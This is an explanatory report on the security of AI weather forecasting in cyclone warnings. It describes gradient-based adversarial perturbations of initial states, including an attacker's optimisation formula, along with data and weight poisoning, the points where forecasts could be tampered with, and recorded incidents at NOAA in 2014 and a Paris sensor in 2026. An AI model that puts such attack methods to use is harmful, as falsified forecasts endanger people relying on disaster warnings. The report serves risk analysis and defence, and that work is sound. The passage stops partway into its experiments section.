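# Security risks of AI weather forecasting in disaster decisions

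## How AI weather forecasts are made and used for cyclone warnings

AI weather forecasting uses neural networks trained on decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the coming hours and days. Physics-based forecasting, also called numerical weather prediction, solves the equations of atmospheric motion on supercomputers. An AI weather model instead applies relationships learned from the historical record and finishes in minutes. Since 2025, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, have consulted AI models when predicting where a storm will go and deciding which coasts to warn.

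An attacker who can work out how a neural network's output responds to its input can design an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input calculated to produce an output of the attacker's choosing. Researchers have done this to AI weather models in experiments, and there are recorded cases of people tampering with weather measurements, but nobody has publicly reported manipulation of an operational AI forecast. How much the experiments should worry a forecasting agency depends on how forecasts are made and where in that process an attacker would have to intervene. Hurricane Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, illustrates the process from the first measurement to the public warning.

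### From measurements to a starting point

Early on 8 October 2026, as Isaias crossed the Gulf, an Air Force Reserve aircraft released a dropsonde, a package of instruments that measures the air as it falls. It recorded an average wind of 76 knots near the surface, and the National Hurricane Center (NHC) upgraded the storm to a hurricane based on that one reading. A second aircraft then scanned the storm with Doppler radar and found winds of up to 80 knots at 500 metres. The NHC's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) used these data to put the storm's maximum sustained wind at 70 knots, or 80 mph.

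Satellites supply nearly 90% of the observations, or weather measurements, that forecasting systems take in, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). Land stations, buoys, balloons, ships and aircraft supply the rest. Aircraft observations matter more than their small share suggests when a storm nears land. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the National Hurricane Center's yearly check of its own accuracy, found smaller track errors when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect, and attributed this to the extra observations, such as those from reconnaissance flights.

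Weather observations come from scattered places and times, but a model needs a complete grid of values. Data assimilation produces this grid by combining new observations with a recent short forecast, which serves as a first guess. It looks for the atmospheric state that fits both, weighting each by its expected error. The error of the short forecast is called background error, and forecasters can only estimate it because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere.

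Suppose that at one grid point the short forecast gives a pressure of 1,004 hPa with a typical error of 2 hPa, and a buoy reads 1,000 hPa with a typical error of 1 hPa. If each value is weighted in inverse proportion to its squared error, the buoy gets four fifths of the weight and the estimate is 1,000.8 hPa. If the buoy falsely read 990 hPa, the estimate would drop to 992.8 hPa, unless a quality check rejected the reading first. In a real system, neighbouring observations would also bring the estimate closer to the true pressure. The effect of a false observation on the model is therefore reduced, and sometimes the observation is excluded entirely.

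Data assimilation produces the initial state, the gridded estimate from which a forecast starts. Few AI models have their own assimilation system. Google DeepMind's model and most others start from the output of the system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), as the hurricane specialist Bryan Norcross told the South Florida Sun Sentinel (2026). A forecaster who compares several AI models is therefore often comparing different calculations from the same initial state, and a fault in that state would affect all of them.

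### How the model steps forward in time

AI weather models represent the atmosphere as a large table of numbers. Google DeepMind's GraphCast divides the globe into a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, about a million in total, and each point has values for wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at many heights. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. The software then drops the oldest state, adds the prediction as the newest, and runs the network again. Forty rounds of this process, which is called autoregressive forecasting, make a ten-day forecast. Because every round after the first uses the network's own output, an error in the initial state, whether natural or planted, passes into every later step and may grow.

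*GraphCast* (2022) reported that its model produced ten-day forecasts in under a minute and was more accurate than the best operational single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 measures. Given the same two input weather states, the model always produces the same single forecast, with no indication of how reliable it is.

GenCast, a later Google model, produces many forecasts for the same period. It is a diffusion model, a type better known for generating images. For each step forward in time, it starts with a grid of random noise in place of the next weather state. The network removes some of the noise, guided by the two preceding weather states, and repeats this at progressively lower noise levels until a plausible next state remains. Different starting noise leads to a slightly different next state, and so to a different forecast. Repeating the whole run yields an ensemble, a set of forecasts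 whose spread shows the range of possible outcomes. If 40 of 50 forecasts take a storm into Florida and 10 take it into Alabama, the forecaster can estimate a roughly 80% chance that it will hit Florida.

The model that the NHC consults uses a third design, which Google DeepMind calls Functional Generative Networks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), a benchmark of AI models on tropical cyclones, describes an ensemble of four separately trained networks, each of which produces multiple forecasts through small learned variations. Because it does not remove noise repeatedly, the model can produce a single 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's specialised chips. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) says that the company increased the number of forecasts it runs at a time from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026 to catch rare events such as sudden intensification. Because the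 designs differ, an attack that succeeds against GenCast or GraphCast in experiments will not necessarily work against the model that the NHC consults.

Nearly all these AI weather models were trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis of the weather since 1940. A reanalysis applies one fixed, modern data assimilation system to old observations to produce a complete and consistent history of the atmosphere on a grid. This history provides many training examples in the same format, each pairing the state of the atmosphere at one time with the state a few hours later, which the model learns to predict. Archives of old forecasts would be less suitable because the forecasts change in character each time a weather service upgrades its system.

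ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane, so it underestimates the strongest winds, and a network trained on it tends to produce storms that are too weak. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, written for ECMWF (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026), describes AI models' "persistent tendency to underestimate storm strength". To address this, Google DeepMind also trained its cyclone model on the IBTrACS archive, which contains expert estimates of position and strength for nearly 5,000 historical storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* notes that developers gave both the newer Google model and the operational version of GenCast a second round of training on the initial states that ECMWF produces every day, to adjust them to live conditions. AI forecasting therefore depends on physics-based forecasting for both the historical weather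 data it trains on and its daily starting point.

### From model output to a public warning

A global weather model outputs grids of wind, pressure and temperature, and a separate program, called a cyclone tracker, has to find the storms in them. TempestExtremes, a widely used tracker, searches each time step for points that pass set thresholds and joins the points from successive steps into a path. *Tianmu-TC* (2026), a paper on a different AI cyclone model, describes thresholds applied to forecasts from Google's NeuralGCM. The rotation of the air about 1.5 km up must change by 0.00006 per second within 5.5 degrees of the storm's centre. A measure of warmth in the upper air must also fall by a fixed amount within 6.5 degrees, which separates tropical cyclones, with their warm cores, from ordinary low-pressure systems. A storm slightly too weak for one threshold disappears from the track,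 even if the underlying fields have hardly changed. Google DeepMind's cyclone model instead produces storm tracks directly, alongside its global weather forecast.

The tracks then go to a human forecaster. The NHC issues a forecast every six hours, three hours after the nominal start of each cycle, with positions and wind speeds for up to five days ahead. Large physics-based models often finish too late to be used in that cycle's forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues cite the US Global Forecast System (GFS), whose 12:00 UTC run arrives at about 16:00, an hour after the forecast has gone out. Forecasters use the 06:00 run instead, shifted so that its six-hour position matches the storm's current one. They also have consensus aids, which combine several models. The best known, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights its members by past performance and is designed to correct their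 biases.

Conventional models at first forecast that Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the outset (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, NPR, 2026). On the morning of 7 October, the NHC moved its track east, though not as far as the DeepMind average or HCCA. It also issued coastal watches, citing the faster and stronger scenarios on the eastern side of its guidance (EconoTimes, *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East*, 2026). The next morning, physics-based models were still further west and AI models further east. The forecaster on duty wrote that the official track still leaned towards the DeepMind average and HCCA, the NHC's best track guidance of the year.

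That forecast put landfall near the border between Alabama and Florida. The hurricane warning covered more than 300 km of coast, from Ocean Springs, Mississippi, to the far side of Bay County, Florida, and the NHC told people in the larger storm surge area to evacuate if local officials said so. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October with winds of 105 mph. Destin is roughly 100 km east of the landfall point forecast a day and a half earlier, but well inside the warning zone. A zone that wide covers ordinary errors in the forecast track, and it would also cover a falsified shift of the same size.

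Forecasters also smooth out changes between successive forecasts, because an evacuation is hard to run on a forecast that swings back and forth. The NHC aims to issue watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or surge arrive, and warnings 36 hours before. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped about while the official track moved steadily east. WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) explains that the NHC accepts some loss of accuracy for that steadiness, and that forecasters wait to see whether a shift is a trend before they follow it. Waiting would limit the effect of a false signal that lasted a single forecast cycle, but it offers less protection against one that persisted, because forecasters treat persistence as the sign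 of a real trend.

### How far agencies rely on AI models

The NHC first used AI models in its real-time work in 2025, and the results were good enough to change habits quickly. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the average of Google DeepMind's ensemble, which the NHC labels GDMI, slightly beat the official Atlantic track forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead and beat the eastern Pacific one from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The comparison leaves out the first storms of the season, before GDMI was available. Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science officer, was more guarded. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes 2025 as a season of experimentation and the official forecast as more skilful than any individual model, though the agency's own track figures no longer fully support the claim about skill.

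The gap widened in 2026. By early September, Google DeepMind's model was more accurate than the National Hurricane Center's (NHC) track forecasts in the Atlantic and the Pacific, by as much as 30% at five days, according to data compiled by former NHC branch chief James Franklin and published by WPLG Local 10. Forecasters treated the model similarly for Isaias and another storm, Iselle. In August, the NHC described its official track for Iselle as "very close" to HCCA and GDMI.

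Other agencies run their own AI models. ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) is a network in the same broad family as GraphCast, trained on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational data. ECMWF put a single-forecast version into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version that July, and runs both alongside its physics-based system. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NHC's parent agency, followed in December 2025 with AI-GEFS, an AI counterpart to its physics-based ensemble. The NHC was evaluating AI-GEFS during the 2026 season, according to WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

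*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) relays preliminary scores for forecasts of the storm's track. The Google models came first, the ECMWF and NOAA AI ensembles second, and the two agencies' physics-based ensembles a distant third. The physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least a day late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Google's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours three days ahead. The scores come from HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC, where he had led the adoption of AI models. They cover only one storm, but they agree with Franklin's figures for the season.

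AI models have done less well at forecasting a cyclone's intensity. NHC director Michael Brennan told Meszaros that the center's blended forecast beat Google DeepMind's model on the intensity of Isaias. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model predicted intensity no better than climate averages would have. ECMWF introduced a correction in August 2026 that cut the error to a third in tests on that season's storms, but it applies only to the single forecast and not yet to the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer.

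Forecasters rely on AI models in the sense that they give them heavy weight when predicting a storm's track, but people still run the process. Brennan describes it as a blend of the best models, and Hogsett points out that physics-based and AI models make different kinds of error, which helps a forecaster who has both. AI models produce forecasts without reasons, which limits human oversight. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told Meszaros that not knowing why the model is right makes meteorologists uncomfortable. Cangialosi, in a set of NHC slides called *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, rates the AI models good for track and intensity but poor for analysing a storm's surroundings. For Isaias, the forecaster could still explain the coming turn north by a ridge of high pressure near the Bahamas and a trough over Texas. A forecaster would at least have reason to doubt a track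 that no such feature explained.

### Gradients and adversarial perturbations

The mathematics used to train a neural network can also be used to attack it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the record. Software does this by computing a gradient, which lists how much the error would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own. A method called backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

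The same pass also gives the gradient for the inputs, with no extra software. This gradient shows how the forecast would change if any wind or temperature value in the initial state were slightly higher. Finding this by trial would take a separate run for each of hundreds of millions of values. To compute gradients for a physics-based model, specialists have to write and maintain a separate program called an adjoint model.

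An example with two inputs shows what an attacker gains by following the gradient. In the example, the forecast landfall moves east by 30*a* − 40*b* kilometres, where *a* is a change in wind at one grid point, in metres per second, and *b* is a change in temperature at another, in degrees. The gradient is (30, −40). If the total change, measured as √(*a*² + *b*²), can be at most 0.5, following the gradient means raising the wind by 0.3 and lowering the temperature by 0.4, which moves the landfall 9 + 16 = 25 km east. Raising the wind by 0.4 and the temperature by 0.3 is a change of the same size, but it moves the landfall 12 − 12 = 0 km.

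The gap between random and coordinated errors grows with the number of inputs. If a model has a million inputs, each able to shift the forecast landfall by one metre within its allowed range, random errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about one kilometre. If every input pushes the same way, the shift is 1,000 km. Real models are not linear, so an attacker has to take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat, and the gain over random errors will differ from this idealised example. But the example explains how changes no larger than ordinary measurement noise can shift the forecast by distances that noise almost never produces.

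Imgrund and colleagues write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, here slightly simplified:

$$\min_{\delta}\; A\big(f(X^{t}+\delta^{t},\; X^{t-1}+\delta^{t-1})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_v = 0,\;\; \sigma_v \le \epsilon \;\text{ for every variable } v$$

Here *X* stands for the two input states, δ for the perturbation added to them, and *f* for the whole forecast up to the target time. *A* is a score that falls as the forecast approaches what the attacker wants. For example, to make the model forecast a false storm over London, *A* can be the negative of the lowest wind speed in the area, so that minimising it raises the wind speed across the area. The conditions on the right are the perturbation budget. For each variable, the changes must average zero and their spread must stay below a small limit ε. The formula alters the gridded initial state after data assimilation,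 not the readings of individual instruments.

GenCast is somewhat harder to attack. It removes noise over many rounds, which makes computing the full gradient impractical. It also starts from random noise, so a perturbation has to work for starting noise that the attacker cannot predict. Imgrund and colleagues got around this by approximating the forecast with fewer noise levels.

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's code and weights. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's inputs and outputs and cannot compute its gradients directly. They can instead train a surrogate, a differentiable model that imitates the original, and use its gradients. White-box access is a realistic assumption for weather models because developers usually publish their work. In August 2026, Google DeepMind released the code and weights of WeatherNext Cyclones,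 the model that ran during the 2025 hurricane season, so that researchers and weather agencies could build on it. By September the company was showing forecasts from an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3, so the public weights may not match the version forecasters are using. An attacker with the right weights would still need a way to put false numbers into ECMWF's initial state.

### Forecasting directly from observations

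Some newer models aim to skip data assimilation, the step between the instruments and the network. Aardvark Weather, which a team led from the University of Cambridge published in 2025, produces a global forecast from satellite, station, ship and balloon readings without a separate assimilation system, although its training still used ERA5. ECMWF's experimental model GraphDOP learns from observations alone. Skipping assimilation could make forecasts faster and cheaper, since assimilation still needs a supercomputer.

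The change would help an attacker in some ways and hinder them in another. An attacker could use gradients to trace the forecast back to a single satellite channel or weather station, and so find which readings are worth falsifying. There would also be no independent short forecast to pull a false reading back towards plausible values, unless the designers built in a check of that kind. However, the attacker could alter only the instruments within reach, which is far more restrictive than being able to adjust every point on a global grid.

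Agencies do not yet base cyclone warnings on such models. Norcross described using AI for data assimilation as the next frontier, which still has to be developed and tested against current methods. To falsify an operational forecast in 2026, an attacker would have to get false observations through data assimilation or alter the initial state after ECMWF had produced it.

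## Where forecasts can be tampered with, and what tampering is on record

An attacker could put false numbers into a cyclone forecast at six points: the instrument, the systems that carry its readings, the initial state, the AI model's training data and weights, the forecast files, and the published warning. Each point requires a different kind of access, and the switch to AI models makes only some of them more dangerous. The two best-documented incidents are an intrusion into the US weather agency's satellite data systems in 2014 and suspected tampering with a thermometer in Paris in 2026. There is no sign in either case that anyone was trying to influence an AI model.

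### Instruments and the networks behind them

An attacker who wants to falsify a reading at its source has to get close to the instrument or work for the organisation that runs it. Getting close is easy at some land stations, which stand unattended in the open, and nearly impossible for a dropsonde falling through a hurricane. The people with a motive are those paid according to what the instrument records, including gamblers and holders of parametric insurance, which pays out when a measurement passes an agreed value and requires no proof of loss.

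AI has so far changed little about how forecasts can be tampered with through false observations. Because of data assimilation, one false thermometer reading still has little effect on a storm's forecast position five days ahead. To shift a forecast track, an attacker would probably have to alter many readings together, each by an amount that looks plausible on its own. Gradients could help the attacker choose the alterations, but those of today's AI models only show how the forecast responds to changes in the gridded initial state, so the attacker would still have to work out which readings would produce the desired change in the grid.

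Altering many readings is more practical in the systems that collect them. Satellite data pass through ground stations and processing centres before they reach a forecasting agency, and someone who controls a processing centre could change all of a satellite's readings. Imgrund and colleagues point out that the data come from many organisations, under different jurisdictions and with different incentives, which gives an attacker many places to try. This variety also limits the damage from one compromised source, because forecasts also use data from all the others.

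A criminal who wants a ransom has more to gain from shutting down an AI forecasting system than from falsifying its output. Falsification suits a state better, and a state that operates weather satellites would not need to break in. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper written at the IT company Eviden under an EU-funded contract with ECMWF, calls it "not unthinkable" that a government would manipulate data from its own satellites as part of a wider conflict. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that as armed forces come to rely on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a possible military strategy, with consequences for civilian users too.

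A state with this kind of access could have corrupted physics-based forecasts decades ago. If the forecast came from an AI model, the state could much more easily calculate which false values would produce the forecast it wanted.

### The initial state

Tampering with the initial state would affect a forecast the most, but the initial state is also one of the hardest places to reach. An attacker would need to change files on the computers of a centre such as ECMWF, or intercept the copies sent to other users. Some of the centre's staff have that access, and a state intelligence service might obtain it. A gambler or a trader would have to recruit or pay someone.

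In their white paper, Mahendran and colleagues define an evasion attack as any manipulation of the data that a finished model receives, and consider it the most serious class of attack on weather forecasting. They expect that an attacker would have to breach the hardware, the transmission or the computing centre, because forecasting centres secure, check and monitor these data. They also say that AI increases the risk because a neural network's gradients make a harmful change easier to calculate. In their view, the same attack on a physics-based model is possible in theory but unfeasible in practice because of the extreme cost and time.

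"Unfeasible" is too strong, because some weather services maintain adjoint models, which an insider could use to compute the gradients. But very few people have an adjoint model and a supercomputer to run it on, whereas anyone can download the code and weights of several leading AI models. AI therefore lets many more people design an attack, but it doesn't give them access to ECMWF's files.

Forecasters tend to trust a track more when models agree on it, so a falsified initial state could do more harm if it led several AI models to the same wrong track. However, a perturbation calculated for one network might affect another much less, and the US physics-based model, the GFS, starts from an initial state that NOAA prepares separately. If the AI models suddenly diverged from the GFS, forecasters would have a reason to look closer, though the two also disagree without any tampering, as they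 did over Hurricane Isaias, when the AI models were right.

### Training data and weights

An attacker could also corrupt the model itself by planting false examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. These examples might make the model less accurate in general, or cause it to predict extreme weather where there is none or miss it where there is. This risk is specific to AI models, because physics-based models do not learn the behaviour of the atmosphere from an archive, although an insider could alter their code.

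Poisoning a model's training data is not a very practical way to tamper with its forecasts. Mahendran and colleagues note that poisoned data have no effect until someone trains a new model on them, and that changes to a well-documented archive such as ERA5 would be easy to detect. An attacker who wants to alter the forecast for a particular storm can hardly time the attack around a training schedule. The risk is somewhat greater for models that developers retrain regularly on recent data, because people have had less time to examine those data and fewer groups hold copies.

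Detecting tampering also depends on someone having an untouched copy to compare. *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data* (Schwägerl, 2026) describes scientists preparing to transfer large amounts of US climate data to repositories in Hamburg because they fear the Trump administration might interfere with the originals. This is a concern about possible tampering, not a case of altered records. It has some bearing on cyclone forecasting because NOAA maintains IBTrACS, the archive of past storms on which Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model. But researchers around the world already have copies of IBTrACS, and changing NOAA's version would not affect a model already trained.

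Someone with access to the finished model could edit its weights directly instead of tampering with the training data. The white paper calls this model poisoning. The most likely culprit would be an insider at the developer or at the agency that runs the model. Mahendran and colleagues rate this risk lower than in other fields, and lower than the risk of evasion attacks. An agency can check for tampering by comparing its file with the developer's original, if the original has not been altered.

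The white paper covers two other types of attack that matter less for cyclone warnings. Privacy attacks steal a model or reconstruct its training data, which gains an attacker little when ECMWF publishes both. Energy-latency attacks use inputs designed to make a network use as much time and power as possible, and they mainly threaten small devices.

The paper also adds a category between white-box and black-box access. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows something about the model, such as how its developers trained it, but does not have its weights. An outsider attacking Google DeepMind's newest cyclone model would be in this position if the model's weights differ from those the company has released.

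### Forecast files and published warnings

After the model has run, an attacker does not need gradients to alter the forecast. Anyone who can change the forecast files before they reach a cyclone tracker could edit the numbers directly to move a storm or weaken it just enough to fall below one of the tracker's thresholds. This requires access to the server that stores the files or the connection that delivers them. System administrators have that access, and a capable intruder might gain it.

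Physics-based forecasts also travel as files and share this weakness, but AI has changed who handles the files. Google DeepMind runs its own model, so the NHC's most accurate track guidance now comes from a private company's computers, and the security of the NHC's forecast depends partly on that company.

A false warning requires the least skill. An attacker could break into an agency's website or one of its accounts, or imitate the agency from outside. Hoaxers could do this, and so could a state that wanted to cause panic or discredit the weather service. A false warning can reach the public within minutes, but the agency's forecasters know what they issued and can correct it quickly. They would find a falsified initial state much harder to recognise, because they would be working from the same false information as everyone else. AI forecasting makes no difference to false warnings, since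 an attacker can write one without altering a forecast.

### Who would gain from a false forecast

Gamblers have more reason to falsify measurements than forecasts, because most weather bets settle on what an official station records. A gambler could still profit from a false forecast by buying a bet at a low price, altering the forecast to raise that price, and selling before the weather arrives.

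In their white paper, Mahendran and colleagues list energy, agriculture and commodities trading among the businesses where someone could profit from a manipulated forecast, because prices respond to expected weather. If traders believe that a hurricane will shut down oil and gas platforms, prices can rise before the storm gets near them. A trader who arranged a false forecast would need others to believe it for only a few hours. Longer-term projections also affect insurance costs and property prices in flood-prone areas, and Mahendran and colleagues see a political motive for manipulating climate models in particular.

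An attacker who wanted a city to evacuate unnecessarily, or to stay put in the path of a storm, would have a harder task. Because forecasters are slow to follow sudden shifts, the attacker would have to keep the forecast false through many cycles while new observations came in. States are the most likely to have both the motive and the means to do that. Traders and gamblers have the most obvious financial motives, but they can generally reach only exposed instruments.

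### The 2014 intrusion at NOAA

In July 2014, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned NOAA that its satellite systems were insecure (*Significant Security Deficiencies in NOAA's Information Systems Create Risk*). The report listed thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Sternstein (2014) in Nextgov. It also described the theft of satellite data from a contractor's personal computer the year before. NOAA could not investigate the theft because the contractor refused to hand over the computer.

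Less than two months later, NOAA found an intruder in its networks. The fullest account is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Successful Cyber Attack Highlights Longstanding Deficiencies in NOAA's IT Security Program* (2016). The intruder compromised three systems at NOAA's satellite data service, then gained access to three more elsewhere in NOAA. A security test 19 months earlier had found the weakness that NOAA believes let the intruder in, but the satellite service had not fixed it.

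One of the compromised systems was the Environmental Satellite Processing Center, which sends satellite data to the National Weather Service, US Navy and Air Force forecasters, and forecasting centres abroad. The intruder had complete control only over parts of a separate office network. NOAA found that the intruder had taken usernames, passwords, details of how NOAA's systems were set up, and records of its investigation of the attack. It could not determine what else the intruder had taken, partly because logs were missing.

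NOAA's own response interrupted the flow of weather data. On 20 October, in what the inspector general calls an unrelated attack, someone defaced a public website on one of the compromised systems. Officials decided they could not wait any longer and disconnected the satellite service's systems, including the processing centre, from the internet. Distribution of satellite data resumed by 22 October, but the service never recovered the data gathered in between. The auditors found that poor management of the network's firewall had prolonged the outage.

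On 22 October, the centre that runs the US forecast models announced that it was missing some of the satellite data it needed and that this would affect its forecasts. Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, reports that NOAA did not mention an intrusion at the time and described the outage as "unscheduled maintenance". The Washington Post revealed the attack three weeks later.

Accounts of the effect on forecasts differ. PBS's *Chinese hackers breach U.S. weather system* (2014), citing the Post, says the attack directly affected the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Security Magazine's *U.S. Weather System Hacked* (2014) quotes a NOAA spokesman as saying that it "did not prevent us from delivering forecasts to the public". Both could be true, since a model can run on incomplete data and produce a slightly worse forecast. The inspector general says that the modelling centre could not fully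 determine the effect, and that a longer outage could have done more harm.

It is also uncertain who was responsible for the intrusion. PBS attributes it to hackers in China, but Dark Reading traces that claim to a congressman's second-hand account, and the inspector general does not name a country in describing the attack.

The inspector general describes stolen information and lost data but does not mention altered observations. The models that lacked data were physics-based, and the modelling centre could see that the data were missing. The case shows that an intruder can get into a system that supplies satellite data to forecast models. It also shows that an agency may be unable to determine afterwards everything an intruder did, which would matter a great deal if the intruder had aimed to change data unnoticed.

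### The Paris temperature readings

Polymarket is an online prediction market where people bet on real events, including the highest temperature in Paris each day. Until April 2026, it settled the Paris bets using a single Météo-France sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April, that sensor recorded sudden jumps of about 4°C and 5°C.

Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that on 15 April the temperature peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped abruptly. On both days, the spike became the highest temperature recorded at the site. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Bubblemaps, according to which no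 other weather station in the area registered the second spike.

The bets on those two days came to about $1.4 million, and each day's total was more than double the usual amount for Paris in April. NPR reports that one trader staked $119 on 15 April, 20 times their typical bet, and made a profit of $21,398, or about 180 times the stake. At those odds, other traders must have thought the day's high was almost settled. The winning trader later deleted the account.

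Reports differ on what the trader bet and how much others won. Insurance Journal describes a bet that 18°C would not be the day's high, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says the bet was that the high would be 22°C. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim) reports that one user won $14,000 on 6 April, while *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha) puts a user's profit that day at almost €30,000. The highest figure is from the Guardian, as relayed in dev.ua's *Criminals likely made tens of thousands of dollars at Polymarket*: three accounts made more than $280,000 on 15 April. Some of the gap may come from counting one account or several, but the reports do not show whether it does. The use of a hair dryer, mentioned in Mealha's headline, is an unverified rumour.

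People outside Météo-France raised the alarm. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first spike the same evening and later reported the second. Ruben Hallali, a former Météo-France employee who runs the weather company HD Rain, also reported the readings. He was already watching that station closely because HD Rain certifies parametric insurance for clients at the airport. Some Polymarket traders questioned the results too.

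After its technicians examined the data and inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police alleging tampering with an automated data processing system. The agency told DL News that it based the complaint on its analysis of the data and on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". These findings make an accidental fault less likely, though the agency has not said what they were.

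Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. It neither cancelled the disputed bets nor refunded them, according to Mealha.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to the national cybercrime police, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) by the French gambling regulator ANJ. In the same document, ANJ announced on 17 July that internet providers had to block Polymarket's website because it considers the site an illegal gambling service. It cited the weather bets as an example of bets that appeared to be rigged. Polymarket has challenged the block in court (24matins, *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer*, 2026). At the end of August, Claims Journal (2026) still described the tampering as suspected, and no arrest or charge had become public.

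Nothing suggests that the spikes changed a weather forecast, or that anyone intended them to. Whoever caused them needed one station's reading to pass a certain value for a few minutes. An adversarial perturbation against an AI model would instead spread small changes across many places so that none of them stands out. Quality checks and data assimilation are designed to catch errors like a 5°C jump at a single station. Hallali told Insurance Journal that the more immediate danger was to aircraft, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the station's readings for take-offs and landings.

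The case is still relevant to forecasting because it suggests that winnings in the tens of thousands of dollars can be enough to motivate someone to tamper with an official instrument. It is also worrying that the same sensor produced another spike nine days after the first, which Infoclimat had flagged within hours. This station had an unusual number of people watching it, including enthusiasts, gamblers and an insurance specialist, while a remote coastal station or an ocean buoy would have far fewer.

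The financial incentive to tamper with forecasts is growing. Claims Journal reports that betting on the weather has boomed. It also reports that under a deal between the prediction market Kalshi and The Weather Company, some weather.com users will see the probabilities implied by Kalshi's bets. If gamblers can influence those bets, they may also influence what the public takes to be a forecast without altering a weather model.

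### Other threats, and the lack of a known attack on an AI forecast

The other cases on record involve threats or disruption rather than false data. An anti-government group called Veterans on Patrol claimed to be watching US weather radar sites in several states and was allegedly looking for ways to disable them, according to NewsNation's *Anti-government group threatens key US weather radar sites*. NOAA told its staff to be vigilant and to report suspicious activity to the police. Disabling a radar would leave forecasters with less information about an approaching storm, but they would know it was missing.

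In discussing ECMWF's infrastructure, Mahendran and colleagues mention an attempted denial-of-service attack, which floods a system with traffic until it stops responding. Even a short interruption is a serious problem for ECMWF because it has to publish its forecasts every day without delay. As with the radar threats, such an attack would cause a visible gap rather than a false forecast.

The February 2026 white paper says that attacks on AI weather models "have not been observed in operational systems" and would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. The tampering in Paris two months later does not contradict this, since nobody there attacked an AI model. But AI models entered routine forecasting only in 2025, so there has been little time for an attack to occur or come to light.

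The absence of known cases is also stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. If someone had forged a hurricane warning or shut down a forecasting centre, the public would almost certainly have heard about it. A well-made perturbation of the initial state would produce what looked like an ordinary bad forecast, and those are common. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to keep the exact input data and compare them with the original observations.

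## Experiments that falsify forecasts of wind, heat and rain

Researchers have run published AI weather models on archived weather data and altered the input, the initial state of the atmosphere, to measure how far an attacker could change a forecast. In most of these experiments, they had the model's weights and could freely alter the initial state, access that a real attacker would first have to obtain. The results therefore show how a falsified initial state would change a forecast, but not how easily anyone could falsify one.

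### Calculated changes and random ones

Forecasts are usually good even though every initial state contains errors. A calculated error is therefore a special threat only if it does more harm than an ordinary error of the same size. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* using FourCastNet, NVIDIA's global AI weather model, which predicts 20 variables, including wind, temperature, pressure and humidity.

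Zhang and colleagues changed the input values by about 5% in two ways. In one run, they raised or lowered each value at random. In the other, they used the gradient to move each value in the direction that would increase the forecast error. The random changes left the wind patterns much the same as in the ordinary forecast, while the gradient-based changes produced false wind patterns and larger errors. Zhang and colleagues show the difference in charts but don't quantify it. Because the changes were equally large in both runs, only their direction can explain the difference.

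This crude attack takes a single step along the gradient and makes the forecast worse in general, so the attacker cannot choose where the false winds appear or what weather they bring. Zhang and colleagues also believe that classical methods, unlike neural networks, are free of this weakness, but they did not test a physics-based weather model.

### Fabricating extreme weather over a chosen city

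Imgrund and colleagues' attack on GenCast gives the attacker much more control. The attacker chooses a place, a time and a type of weather, and an optimisation program searches for changes to the model's two input states that will make it forecast that weather.

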